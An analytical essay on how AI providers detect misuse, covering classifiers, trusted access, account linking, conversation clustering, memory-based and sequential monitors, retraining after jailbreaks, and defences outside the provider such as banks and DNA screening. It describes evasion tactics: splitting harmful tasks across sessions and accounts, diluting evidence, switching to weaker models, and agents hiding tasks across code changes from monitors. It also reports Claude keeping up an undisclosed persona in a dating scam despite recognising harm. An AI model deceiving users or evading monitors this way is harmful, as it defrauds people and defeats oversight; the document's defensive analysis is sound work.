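Anthropic's September report includes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biology that could serve medicine or weapons. All five involved people in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, or resellers who hid their location. The company doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

Anthropic's classifiers made a difference in two of the cases. In the first, they blocked every request for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The work was planned for a military research institute, and the block led to the investigation that uncovered the platform described earlier. In the second, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block that subject, so the researcher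 used two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that the two models gave mainly clerical help. New accounts would not have helped the researcher get around the classifiers, because they blocked the subject for every user.

The other three cases went differently. One customer of the relay that had more than a dozen users had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The project aimed to find genes that help these viruses evade the immune system, and to show that removing one made a virus less harmful. Because of that aim, the classifiers didn't block it, although the same knowledge could help someone keep or strengthen the gene's effect. Another researcher built a catalogue of venom components and a system for designing new ones, partly to develop painkillers. A third redesigned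 toxins for a national programme and told Claude to describe them vaguely in progress reports.

The classifiers let most of the venom and toxin work through by design. They are meant to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these were trained scientists studying new compounds. A stricter classifier would also have blocked much of the same work by people developing medicines. Anthropic argues that a classifier can't reliably infer intent from such technical requests, so it can't prevent the harm while allowing the benefit. It concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is *trusted access*, which limits them to users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked.

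The first part of this argument is convincing. If a vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme send the same request, no threshold can separate them, and the provider needs information from outside the exchange. The claim that trusted access is the only remedy is weaker. Anthropic chose the five cases and reports no harm from them. The people involved were working scientists, and at least some had the backing of a credible institution, so an identity check alone might well have approved them. The provider would also have to judge the institution and the purpose, and in the toxin case the stated purpose was largely medical. Anthropic's regional rules already excluded these users, and it banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking those rules.

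Some evidence suggests that restricting access to a model deters large-scale copying. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public, while seven Chinese labs targeted its generally available models after February. Anthropic can report only the attempts it notices, but a campaign of millions of exchanges would be hard to hide among a small number of approved customers.

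Trusted access is also cheaper than checking everybody, since only people who want the risky capability need to apply. OpenAI already does this for hacking, letting vetted defenders use Astra abilities that other customers can't. If 100,000 of a provider's 50 million users apply, and staff spend two hours on each application at $30 an hour, the vetting costs $6 million. A $2 check on every user would cost $100 million. Approved scientists also avoid the refusals that heavily affect fields such as protein design.

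The burden falls on people the provider rejects and people who never apply. A student, an amateur or the founder of a two-person company may have no institution to vouch for them. Rules based on nationality or employer also exclude many harmless projects. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

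Approval also makes an account more valuable to steal or resell. In February, Anthropic said that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, and it tightened its checks on all three. A provider therefore has to keep watching the users it has vetted. Reviewing 100,000 accounts for half an hour each per month, at $30 an hour, would cost $18 million a year, three times as much as the initial vetting.

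## What can detection across many accounts see that a check on one exchange cannot?

A China-based studio ran the dating-app network described earlier, with more than 4,700 AI personas on over 20 apps. Their 2.36 million messages in two weeks of April 2026 involved at least 25,000 people, or roughly 94 messages per person. The studio advertised the service as fully human and sold users coins to keep chatting. According to Anthropic's September report, neither the deception nor the way the studio made money was visible within any single exchange.

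The studio instructed each persona never to reveal that it was automated, but an honest companion app might use the same instruction to keep a character believable for customers who know they are talking to a machine. The fraud depended on facts outside the conversation, such as the advertising and the real people the studio paid to make live video calls so that users would trust the other profiles. Other companies' models suggested replies for these workers and edited the photos, so Anthropic's traffic showed only part of the operation. In a few sampled exchanges, Claude's reasoning contained remarks recognising the harm, though Claude stayed in character. One such remark proves little, but a provider that collected them across the whole network would have had reason to investigate.

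Smaller frauds can look just as innocent. In 2025 Anthropic banned a recruitment scammer who pasted in clumsy English and asked Claude to make it read like a native speaker's, a request that millions of honest people also make.

### Counting flags and linking accounts

Counting flags per account is the simplest way to look beyond a single exchange. In an earlier example, a provider reviewed accounts with three flags in a month. An attacker with 100 accounts and two flags on each would avoid review. If the provider could link those accounts, it would see 200 flags, compared with about 30 in total for 100 honest users.

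A provider can recognise that accounts have a common owner by payment details, hours of activity, or infrastructure such as internet addresses. Anthropic investigated the relay behind the orthopoxvirus grant application and traced operator logins there to proxies that a banned account farm had also used. In a Chinese surveillance operation, shared infrastructure led Anthropic to a second group of accounts. In two other cases, the link was a commercial VPN's exit point, which is weaker evidence because the VPN's honest customers use it too.

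Chance matches are a serious problem when a provider compares every account with every other. Suppose one pair of honest accounts in 1,000 shares a range of internet addresses, and one pair in 100 keeps similar hours. If these traits are independent, one pair in 100,000 matches on both. But 50 million accounts form 1.25 quadrillion pairs, so about 12.5 billion innocent pairs would match. If the provider instead compares one flagged account with the rest, it makes only 50 million comparisons and finds about 500 innocent matches. Adding a payment clue that matches one honest pair in 10,000 would remove nearly all of those. Even an unreliable flag is therefore useful as a starting point for the search.

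Anthropic tries to attribute reseller accounts to a specific organisation and act against all of them together, because banning them one by one would show the operator which accounts to replace. But one network can serve several organisations, as with the distillation accounts that carried requests for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Shared infrastructure therefore doesn't prove a shared purpose, and banning a whole network may also cut off customers who did nothing harmful.

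### Grouping what people ask for

A provider can also start from the content of conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for clustering them. A small model first summarises each conversation by attributes such as its topic, leaving out private details. Software then converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries with similar numbers. A larger model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and description for the group.

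Clio then sorts these groups into a few dozen broad categories. An analyst can open "Writing" and find a narrower category for formulaic articles aimed at search engines. A single article of this kind is ordinary marketing, but with Clio, Anthropic found and banned a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to produce search-engine spam.

Clio identified the right broad category for 94% of 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, compared with 5% for random guessing. This test measures topic sorting, which is easier than detecting misuse. Clio would probably have grouped the dating personas with the companion apps.

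Summarising every conversation costs about as much as screening every exchange. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. For the provider with a billion exchanges a day, assuming ten exchanges per conversation, that comes to about $49,000 a day, close to the $50,000 for classifiers with a 1% overhead. But a search for large operations can use a sample. Sampling one conversation in a hundred would cost about $490 a day and still include around 170 of the dating network's conversations daily. Somebody who needs only one conversation would have a 99% chance of not being in the sample.

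To protect privacy, Clio also discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. If a provider applied the same rule when searching for misuse, it would miss an attacker who used only a handful of accounts.

The companion technique, hierarchical summarization, suits closer investigation. A model summarises each of an account's conversations, then summarises the summaries, so an investigator can read one page instead of a thousand conversations. The first round may drop a detail that seems trivial until it is combined with others. Anthropic describes investigations with these tools as a safety net for harms that its standard detection misses.

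### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose a character declines a video call in 20% of a scam network's exchanges and in 10% of ordinary exchanges with similar apps. Blocking every such exchange would stop a fifth of the network's exchanges but also a tenth of the ordinary ones, which is far too many for so small a benefit.

The same signal becomes strong across 1,000 linked exchanges. An honest group would contain about 100 refused calls, give or take ten, and the scam would contain about 200. If the provider investigates every group with at least 150 refused calls, it will almost always flag the scam, and it will flag only about one in two million honest groups. A provider that divided a billion daily exchanges into a million such groups would get about one false alarm every two days.

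This works only if the errors are independent, and in practice they often have a common cause. All 1,000 exchanges might come from an honest companion app whose characters decline every video call because the software can't make one. Let ρ be the correlation between any two exchanges in the same honest group. Then n linked exchanges carry only as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at just 0.01, a thousand exchanges are worth about 91. Roughly 6% of honest groups would then reach the threshold, and the provider would get 60,000 false alarms a day instead of one every two days. More data of the same kind would hardly help, since even a million exchanges would be worth no more than 100.

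An honest app may have a good reason to decline video calls, but that reason wouldn't explain why its accounts use disposable email addresses or stolen cards. If such details are unrelated to the content of the conversations, they can distinguish the scam from the honest app even when no number of additional messages would.

The hard part in the dating case was knowing which exchanges belonged together and what to count in them. There was no shortage of exchanges, since the personas sent about 7,000 messages an hour and a thousand exchanges accumulated in under nine minutes.

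### Safeguards with a memory

A harmful task can look harmless when it is split into pieces. An Iranian operator used free Claude accounts in 16 single-person organisations to build malware and a phishing site, dividing the projects into ordinary web-development requests. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent when the operator split the work into smaller sessions.

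For *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built a test for this kind of misuse. They wanted questions that guarded models refuse and weak unguarded models get wrong, since otherwise an attacker would have no reason to trick a strong model. They generated 4,800 candidates and ended up with 50 biology questions, plus some on cybersecurity. With GPT-5 as the target, splitting up the questions raised the share answered correctly from 1.3% to 50.6%.

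A classifier that read one request at a time performed poorly on the pieces, with an AUC of 0.60. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. After training on examples of such pieces, the classifier reached 0.76.

They then added memory to the safeguard. For each user, it stores up to 30 of the most suspicious requests so far, and a model reads them together to judge the user. A simpler design that stores only the latest requests fails when harmless requests push out the harmful ones. The table shows the gain from memory and a similar comparison from *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*.

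| Test and model | AUC without memory | AUC with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 8B, retrained | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Brown and colleagues, Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| *Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Gemma 4 26B | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The larger Llama model benefited much more, probably because it was better at reasoning over 30 requests at once. But even 0.86 is too low for automatic bans. If the scores of honest and harmful users follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1% of honest users catches about 21% of harmful ones, up from 6% without memory. A provider with 50 million users would wrongly flag about 500,000 people.

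The memory adds one model call per request, which Brown and colleagues consider relatively inexpensive. But each call covers about 30 requests instead of one, and a 70-billion-parameter model isn't cheap to run on all traffic. A provider could save money by calling the model only when a new request enters the stored list. If suspicious requests arrive in random order, this happens only about 107 times in a user's first 400 requests.

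In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed a sequential monitor, which reads a conversation as it grows and estimates whether the requests add up to a harmful goal. The *Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* reran several versions, one of which caught 94% of the split-up tasks with a false-positive limit of 10%. A monitor that saw only the agent's latest message caught 78%, and the best monitor with the full history caught 96%. Access to the full history therefore cut the share of missed attacks from about 22% to about 4%.

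That false-positive limit would be far too high in practice. With 100 million conversations a day, it would allow ten million false alarms. A sequential monitor also rereads the whole conversation at each step, so over a conversation of 100 messages it processes 5,050 messages instead of 100, unless it can reuse earlier computation.

More history isn't always enough. The benchmark cites a 2026 study by Hills and colleagues of AI agents that spread a hidden task over a series of code changes. Monitors that only saw more history failed, and only one that kept track of the growing suspicion caught the agent. Detection also depends on what the monitor rates. On prompt injections, a monitor that read the full history had an AUC of 0.52, close to guessing, when it rated the intent of the requests, and 0.985 when it rated the agent's actions.

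All these tests assume that the provider knows which requests belong together. Keeping a separate memory for each user is of little use against an attacker who splits requests across 100 accounts, as in the distributed agent attacks discussed earlier.

### Retraining on one observed attack

Detecting one attack can protect every account if the provider uses that attack to improve its classifier. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this with six kinds of jailbreak and three models. They gave the defender one successful example of each kind, had a language model write about 1,000 variations on each kind, and retrained the classifier on those variations and harmless requests.

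New attacks of the same kinds became more than 240 times less likely to succeed, and modified versions that the defender had not seen became more than 15 times less likely. An attacker who keeps using the same kind of jailbreak therefore needs more attempts per success, by the same factors. The retrained classifier's threshold was set to preserve the original refusal rate, and refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly in the test.

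The 15-fold reduction is the better estimate for a real attacker, who would change the attack after the first blocks. Even that may overstate the protection, because the researchers chose the modified versions in advance, while a real attacker can keep adjusting to the new classifier. UK AISI warns that better classifiers alone may not stop its automated search, which is a general procedure and doesn't depend on one weakness that a provider can patch.

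The gain also depends on how soon the provider detects and stops a jailbreak. The attacker described earlier spends $1,000 finding a universal jailbreak, then sends 6,000 requests an hour from 100 accounts. If detection and retraining take a day, the attacker gets 144,000 answers, and the search adds less than a cent to the cost of each. If they take an hour, the search adds 17 cents per answer. If the provider stops the jailbreak after 100 uses, the search adds $10 per answer.

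Peng and colleagues assume that the provider can recognise a successful jailbreak after the answer has gone out, for instance with a slower model or a human reviewer, but they don't say how long that takes. This would not have worked in the dating case. The individual messages looked harmless, so a classifier trained to block them would also have blocked honest companion apps.

### Misuse that leaves too little to find

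Someone who wants one dangerous answer may finish before enough evidence accumulates. In the video-call example, each exchange with a refused call doubles the odds that a group is malicious, and each exchange without one lowers them by a ninth. A malicious project of 50 exchanges would typically contain ten refused calls, and together the 50 exchanges would raise the odds about ninefold. If one group in a million is malicious, the chance that this group is malicious would then be only about one in 110,000. For misuse of this kind, pooling helps only if the individual signals are much stronger or the project takes many more steps.

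Attackers can also dilute the evidence with harmless traffic. If the dating network added nine ordinary exchanges for every scam message, its rate of refused calls would fall from 20% to 11%, close to the ordinary 10%. The provider would then need about 100 times as many exchanges to be equally certain, while the attacker would pay for only ten times as many. At one cent per message, the network's bill would rise from $23,600 to $236,000. That might make a profitable scam unprofitable, but someone who needs only 50 useful exchanges would pay just $4.50 more.

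A memory that keeps only the most suspicious requests resists dilution better than an average does, but Brown and colleagues found that adding harmless requests still raised every classifier's false-positive rate considerably.

Spreading the traffic thinly takes more accounts. If the dating network had used each account for only ten messages, it would have needed 236,000 of them. They would cost $1.2 million at $5 each, but only $23,600 at ten cents. The value of looking for patterns therefore depends on the price of an account. Looking for patterns also raises that price, because accounts that have to look unrelated need separate cards, addresses and connections.

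The provider has much less to analyse when customers have zero data retention. Tamkin and colleagues left such customers out of their analysis of Claude's users. The platform that served the chikungunya researchers sent its traffic through a zero-retention service, which hid the content. Without stored text, a provider can't cluster old conversations, reread a user's most suspicious requests, or retrain a classifier on past examples.

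A provider that doesn't store customers' conversations may still be able to keep payment records and a running count of flags. But a count is a poor basis for a ban, because nobody can check later whether the flags were right. The zero-retention system that OpenAI is testing has the same problem. Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that trusted access has to come with some data retention. Anthropic also has to defend that policy to its business customers, but the chikungunya platform is a good argument for it.

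### The privacy objection

Most of the conversations in any search for misuse come from honest users. To protect their privacy, Clio shows analysts summaries of groups of conversations rather than individual ones. A model leaves out private details at two stages, Clio drops small groups, and another model removes any summary that still contains private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final summaries.

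In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested these protections against a deliberate attacker, using a local copy of Clio on synthetic medical conversations mixed with real chats. An attacker who could add conversations to the pool and knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom recovered the patient's medical history in up to 65% of cases, with almost no wrong answers. Fewer patients were vulnerable in larger pools. The checks by another language model missed major leaks.

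Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but questioned how feasible the attack was. It told the researchers it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026 it opened the system, now called Anthropic Insights, to some outside researchers and published summaries from their work. It also commissioned an outside audit, whose testers could not reidentify any user.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit left out the possibility that an outside researcher, or someone the researcher knows, plants conversations before a study begins. In their view, privacy then depends mainly on how hard it is to plant enough conversations, possibly millions. Resellers and labs have sent Claude millions of exchanges through the networks of fake accounts described earlier, which supports their argument. The tools that make mass misuse possible would also help an attacker extract private facts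 from the system meant to detect it.

Still, the attacker has to see the summaries, and a provider can search for misuse without publishing any. The objection therefore applies more to opening the data to researchers than to detection inside the company. Formal privacy guarantees, which the system URANIA provides, would limit how much any single conversation could affect the published result. They suit a search for mass misuse fairly well, because a thousand linked conversations can together have a noticeable effect on that result. Tamkin and colleagues thought such guarantees would be difficult to apply to Clio's detailed descriptions.

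Banning a network creates a privacy problem inside the company, because somebody has to trace an anonymous summary back to particular accounts. Some of those accounts will belong to people who did no harm. The *Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* calls a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and reports that, for most of the models tested, even monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28–48% of the conversations in which the agent refused immediately. A provider can limit the intrusion by keeping text only briefly and requiring several kinds of evidence before anyone reads it, but both rules also make some misuse harder to find.

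### How the layers depend on each other

When a classifier blocks an exchange, the lead it gives investigators can be more valuable than the refusal itself. Without the flag on the chikungunya grant application, Anthropic would have had to look for the platform behind it among all its other customers.

Classifiers also need enforcement, because attackers can learn from each visible block or answer whether that version of a request works. Anthropic says one lab sent over 12,000 test requests to learn which would extract Claude's reasoning, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. If blocks have no further consequences, each test costs only the price of a request. If an account costs $5 and is banned after ten blocks, each blocked request costs an extra 50 cents. UK AISI's automated search didn't have to pay this extra cost.

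Linking accounts makes bans even more expensive for the operator, because the provider can close a hundred accounts on the evidence from ten. Bans also make later links easier to find. Anthropic could connect the orthopoxvirus relay to a known account farm because it had banned the farm and kept a record of its proxies. Clio also helps the checks on single exchanges, since Anthropic uses it to find subjects on which its classifiers flag too much or too little.

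Because of this dependence, if a classifier misses a kind of fraud, a system that only counts its flags will miss it too, however many accounts it covers. In the dating case, the conversations gave a classifier little to flag. But most of the accounts came from Chinese reseller networks, which Anthropic often disrupts through general checks for account abuse that don't depend on what the personas said.

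## What can defences outside the AI provider do?

Fraudsters whom Claude refuses can try another company's chatbot, or download an open-weight model and run it without a classifier. Blocking them prevents only the harm they couldn't do with the next best tool. Clymer and colleagues subtract the harm that people would do without an AI assistant, and the same reasoning applies to the harm they would do with a different assistant.

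The correction can change which safeguards are worth buying. In the earlier threshold example, blocking a harmful exchange prevented $100,000 of harm, and detecting it later through a silent flag prevented $20,000. If attackers could do 70% as much harm with an unguarded model, those benefits would fall to $30,000 and $6,000, still above the respective costs of $6,250 and $3,900 per extra catch. If they could do 90% as much, the benefits would fall to $10,000 and $2,000, and silent flags would no longer be worth their cost.

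### How good are the alternatives?

The testing company Vals had AI models try to break into two simulated corporate networks. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, an OpenAI model reserved for approved security customers achieved about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight model from DeepSeek achieved 73%. An attempt cost $2–3 with DeepSeek's model and $17–46 with OpenAI's. An attacker who had to use DeepSeek's model would achieve about a tenth fewer objectives, for much less money.

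The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the models had to get from one company's network into another's. There OpenAI's model reached 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's 21. Closed models also did better in other tests of difficult work. In *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*, the security firm Hacktron reports that frontier models adapted one exploit to a new target within hours, while the open models it tried never did. According to The Decoder, the British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot, was far behind the leading US models at developing exploits. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not block such work. So a safeguard on a leading model makes the most difference to attackers with difficult aims and little to someone who wants a scam letter.

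UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models in months. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu (Z.ai), did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. For open models released from January to September 2025, UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

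Mantell and Stewart (2026) give a more recent estimate in *The Epoch Brief*, from the research organisation Epoch AI. Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch's index of hacking ability, about where the best closed models were six to seven months before October. GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 scored 162 in April, while the current leaders score 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

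We can't conclude that the lag grew between July and October, because UK AISI counts from one release to another, while Epoch AI counts back from October. GLM-5.3 was released in August, about five months after GPT-5.4. For general ability, Epoch's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

### Why the lag turns a safeguard into a delay

A provider's classifiers and bans don't cover open-weight models running elsewhere, and nobody can recall the copies. UK AISI adds that refusal training is often easy to undo. Even a perfect safeguard on a hosted model therefore keeps an ability from determined attackers only until an open-weight model has it too.

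The value of the delay depends on how defenders use it. Suppose a new ability would cause $10 million of harm a month, open models take six months to match it, and six months of preparation would steadily cut the monthly harm to $5 million. The table shows the resulting harm if the safeguard works perfectly until the open model arrives.

| | Harm in the first year | Harm in each later year |
|---|---|---|
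| No safeguard, no preparation | $120 million | $120 million |
| Safeguard only | $60 million | $120 million |
| Preparation only | $75 million | $60 million |
| Safeguard and preparation | $30 million | $60 million |

The safeguard protects people during the months when they are least prepared, but only preparation has a lasting effect. The leading models keep improving, though, so their safeguards always cover the newest abilities. The same reasoning suggests that a provider could relax its classifiers for abilities that open models have already matched, so honest users would face fewer refusals.

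That would be a mistake where attackers can't easily switch to an open model. Running a large one takes some skill and either expensive hardware or a company willing to host it. This obstacle shrinks with time. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier models within a year. UK AISI's estimate covers only hacking, so it doesn't show when open models will match closed ones in biology.

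Developers of open models can delay access too. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That is enough time to fix a few urgent flaws, but far too little for most organisations to change how they work.

Distillation is an exception to much of this. A lab that wants to copy the best model gains little from a weaker open one, so it has to go to another leading provider. If copying helps open models catch up, blocking it also lengthens the delay for every other kind of misuse. In the example without preparation, each additional month of delay would prevent another $10 million of harm.

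### Sharing information between providers

A distiller banned by one leading provider has only a few others to try, so those providers gain a lot by sharing information. In April 2026, news emerged that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were doing so through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* says the purpose is to detect distillation that breaks the companies' terms of service. OpenAI confirmed that it takes part, while Anthropic, Google and the forum declined to comment.

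Cybersecurity companies have long shared data on attackers and their tactics in this way. Anthropic says that, outside the forum, it also passes intelligence from its misuse cases to authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Its September report names malware that other defenders can look for.

Suppose an attacker holds 100 accounts with each of three providers, at $5 an account. If one provider bans its 100, the attacker loses $500 and moves to the other two. If the providers share the details that link the accounts, they can close all 300, and the attacker loses $1,500 and has no accounts left. But sharing also spreads mistakes, since an honest customer wrongly banned by one provider could lose access to all three and have to appeal to each.

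Competition law makes the companies cautious, because rivals who exchange lists of customers to turn away could appear to be agreeing on whom to serve. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* reports that the three companies are unsure how much they may legally share and would welcome clearer rules. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed a centre for sharing such information, partly to counter distillation. In August, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discussed a proposed bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security.

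There is little public evidence that the sharing has reduced copying. Anthropic credited industry partners with helping to confirm who was behind the February campaigns, so sharing can help with attribution. But the campaign it attributes to Alibaba began in late April, after the cooperation was public, and grew over the summer. It might have grown faster without the cooperation, but nobody has published figures that would settle this. In September, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) described growing concern among American companies and officials. Buyers of old transcripts need no account with any provider, and Martindale noted that purchases of conversations from third parties are especially hard to stop.

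### Finding the chokepoint

Some of an attacker's resources are much harder to replace than accounts. In the best-known study of this, *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues collected three months of spam email, followed its links to the shops it advertised, and bought goods to see which banks took the payments. The shops used many web addresses and servers, but three banks handled the payments for 95% of the spam-advertised medicines, replica goods and software in the study.

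A bank that handles payments for spammers is a *chokepoint*, a resource that many attackers need and few suppliers provide. Suppose a shop that advertises through spam earns $10,000 a day. If it loses its web address, it can buy another for $10 within an hour. If its bank closes its account and it needs two weeks to find another bank, it loses $140,000 in sales. A filtered spam message costs the sender almost nothing, so Levchenko and colleagues argued that action against payments would hurt spammers more than most technical measures.

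Their study measured the bottleneck but did not test the effect of closing it. A follow-up by McCoy and colleagues, *Priceless* (2012), examined cases in which brand owners made undercover purchases and complained to the card networks. Banks closed merchant accounts as a result, and some sellers then had serious trouble taking payments. This approach works only against crimes that need a supplier like these banks, so it would not stop a spy who steals documents and has no merchant account.

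Servers are a weaker chokepoint. Operation Endgame, an international police campaign that began in 2024, has disrupted many of the services criminals use to spread malware, and took down 106 servers and domains in one recent action. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* reports that several services disrupted in earlier rounds returned, one within three months, one within five and one within six. Like the safeguards on a hosted model, these raids delayed criminals by a few months.

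### Scams: banks and telephone companies

A scammer can write letters with any model, but the victim's money usually has to pass through a bank. The bank can check whether the recipient's name matches the account, hold an unusual transfer, or close the account that receives the money. Telephone companies can block calls and texts that falsely display a bank's number or name, and none of these measures depends on who or what wrote the message.

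The banks have more reason to act if they bear the losses. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most victims who were tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, so the receiving firm also has a reason to look for scammers among its customers. Customers indirectly face higher charges and delayed payments. When a bank holds a payment to a real builder, that is a false positive, as it is when an AI model refuses a legitimate question about protein design.

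Australia offers some evidence that outside defences reduce scam losses. Its National Anti-Scam Centre, which brings together banks, telephone companies and online platforms, reported in March 2025 that scam losses had fallen by 25.9% in 2024, to A$2.03 billion. Generative AI was widely available at the time. But several measures changed at once and not every victim reports a loss, so we can't tell how much any one control contributed.

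These controls can work well alongside an AI provider's classifier. In an earlier example, the classifier raised a scammer's cost per letter from 51 to 70 cents. If the average letter brings in $1, that leaves a profit of 30 cents. If banks stop 40% of the payments and there is no classifier, the average letter brings in 60 cents and the profit is 9 cents. With both measures, the scammer loses an average of 10 cents per letter. A scammer who switches to an open-weight model avoids the classifier and makes 9 cents again, so banks would have to stop about half of the payments to make the scam unprofitable on their own.

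### Software: repairing flaws before attackers use them

Software updates protect people whatever model the attacker uses, and AI has made it much easier to find the flaws that need fixing. In February 2026, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity. That is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

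Mozilla then got access to the stronger Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla attributes the change to more capable models and to its own better methods for directing them and filtering out false reports.

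Mediafax summarises a study of 13 large American firms that received Mythos Preview in April through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders. They disclosed about 120% more flaws when compared with 267 Chinese technology firms that could not join, and about 40% more when compared with 26 large firms outside China, which are probably more like them. Anthropic chose the participants, so they may have been ready to improve anyway. The study also counts only disclosed flaws and does not measure how many attacks were prevented.

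The benefit of fixing 423 flaws in Firefox depends on how many remain. Suppose attackers search at random and all flaws are equally easy to find. If Firefox had 500 flaws before the repairs, 77 would remain, and finding one would cost an attacker about 6.5 times as much. If it had 5,000, the cost would rise by only 9%. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla says the industry has traditionally aimed to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets can afford them. Mozilla now believes defenders can win decisively, which assumes that the supply of flaws is limited and that defenders can find most of them first.

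The software's maker bears most of the cost of checking reports and writing fixes. AI companies have subsidised the search for flaws, but jyn.dev, a programmer's blog, points out that both Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak became paid products after the initial funding. Volunteers who maintain free software may not be able to afford these products.

A published fix can also help attackers until users receive it, because anyone can study the change to see what was wrong. The time between publication and delivery is called the *patch gap*. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that GLM 5.3 exploited this gap in six recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. A similar attempt against Google's Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). This shows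 how much the cost of an attack can differ between two browsers, though it doesn't prove that Chrome is safe from stronger models.

Mozilla repaired the previously unknown flaw used in the experiment on 27 October. Thomas reports in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that Mozilla also plans to space out repairs to different layers of Firefox, so that attackers get fewer clues about several layers at once. It already keeps some tests secret until the update reaches users. These measures have few drawbacks, though spacing out repairs could leave some flaws open for longer.

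Users also have to install the update. Plex, which makes media software, repaired four flaws in early August, and the US cybersecurity agency added them to its list of exploited flaws on 20 October. Installing the repairs sooner would have helped in that case. It would not have helped with a flaw in the programming language PHP that Hacktron also describes, because somebody tried to exploit it four days before the repair came out.

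### Biology: screening orders for DNA

Someone with instructions for making a virus still needs the genetic material, and may have to order it from a company that makes DNA. The company can compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, then check the customer if it finds a match. This defence still works after a chatbot has given a dangerous answer, so it is useful against misuse that needs only one answer.

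It also has an easier base-rate problem than an AI provider. If a company gets 5,000 orders a day and flags 1% of them, its staff have to review 50, compared with the 500,000 flags a day in the earlier example. They can also ask the customer for an explanation before shipping anything. The company pays for the software and the reviewers, and its honest customers wait longer. A competitor that skips the checks can charge less and deliver sooner, which is a strong argument for making screening compulsory. If screening is voluntary, a customer refused by one company can look for a less careful one.

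DNA screening software also has to be updated as AI improves. In *Science* in October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that existing screening software missed many of them. The team then worked with the software's makers to update it, and the updated software caught about 97% of the redesigned versions most likely to work. The test was done on computers, with no real orders, so it measured how well the software recognises sequences, not how many attacks it prevents. DNA screening also can't stop someone who makes a chemical weapon or already has the organism.

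### Where should the defences go?

In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can judge whether a model's output is dangerous without knowing how people will use it. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email will carry an advertisement or a fraudulent link. An email filter can examine the link, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences there, downstream of the model. The dating apps and the toxin research discussed earlier support their argument, because in both cases the provider needed facts from outside the exchange.

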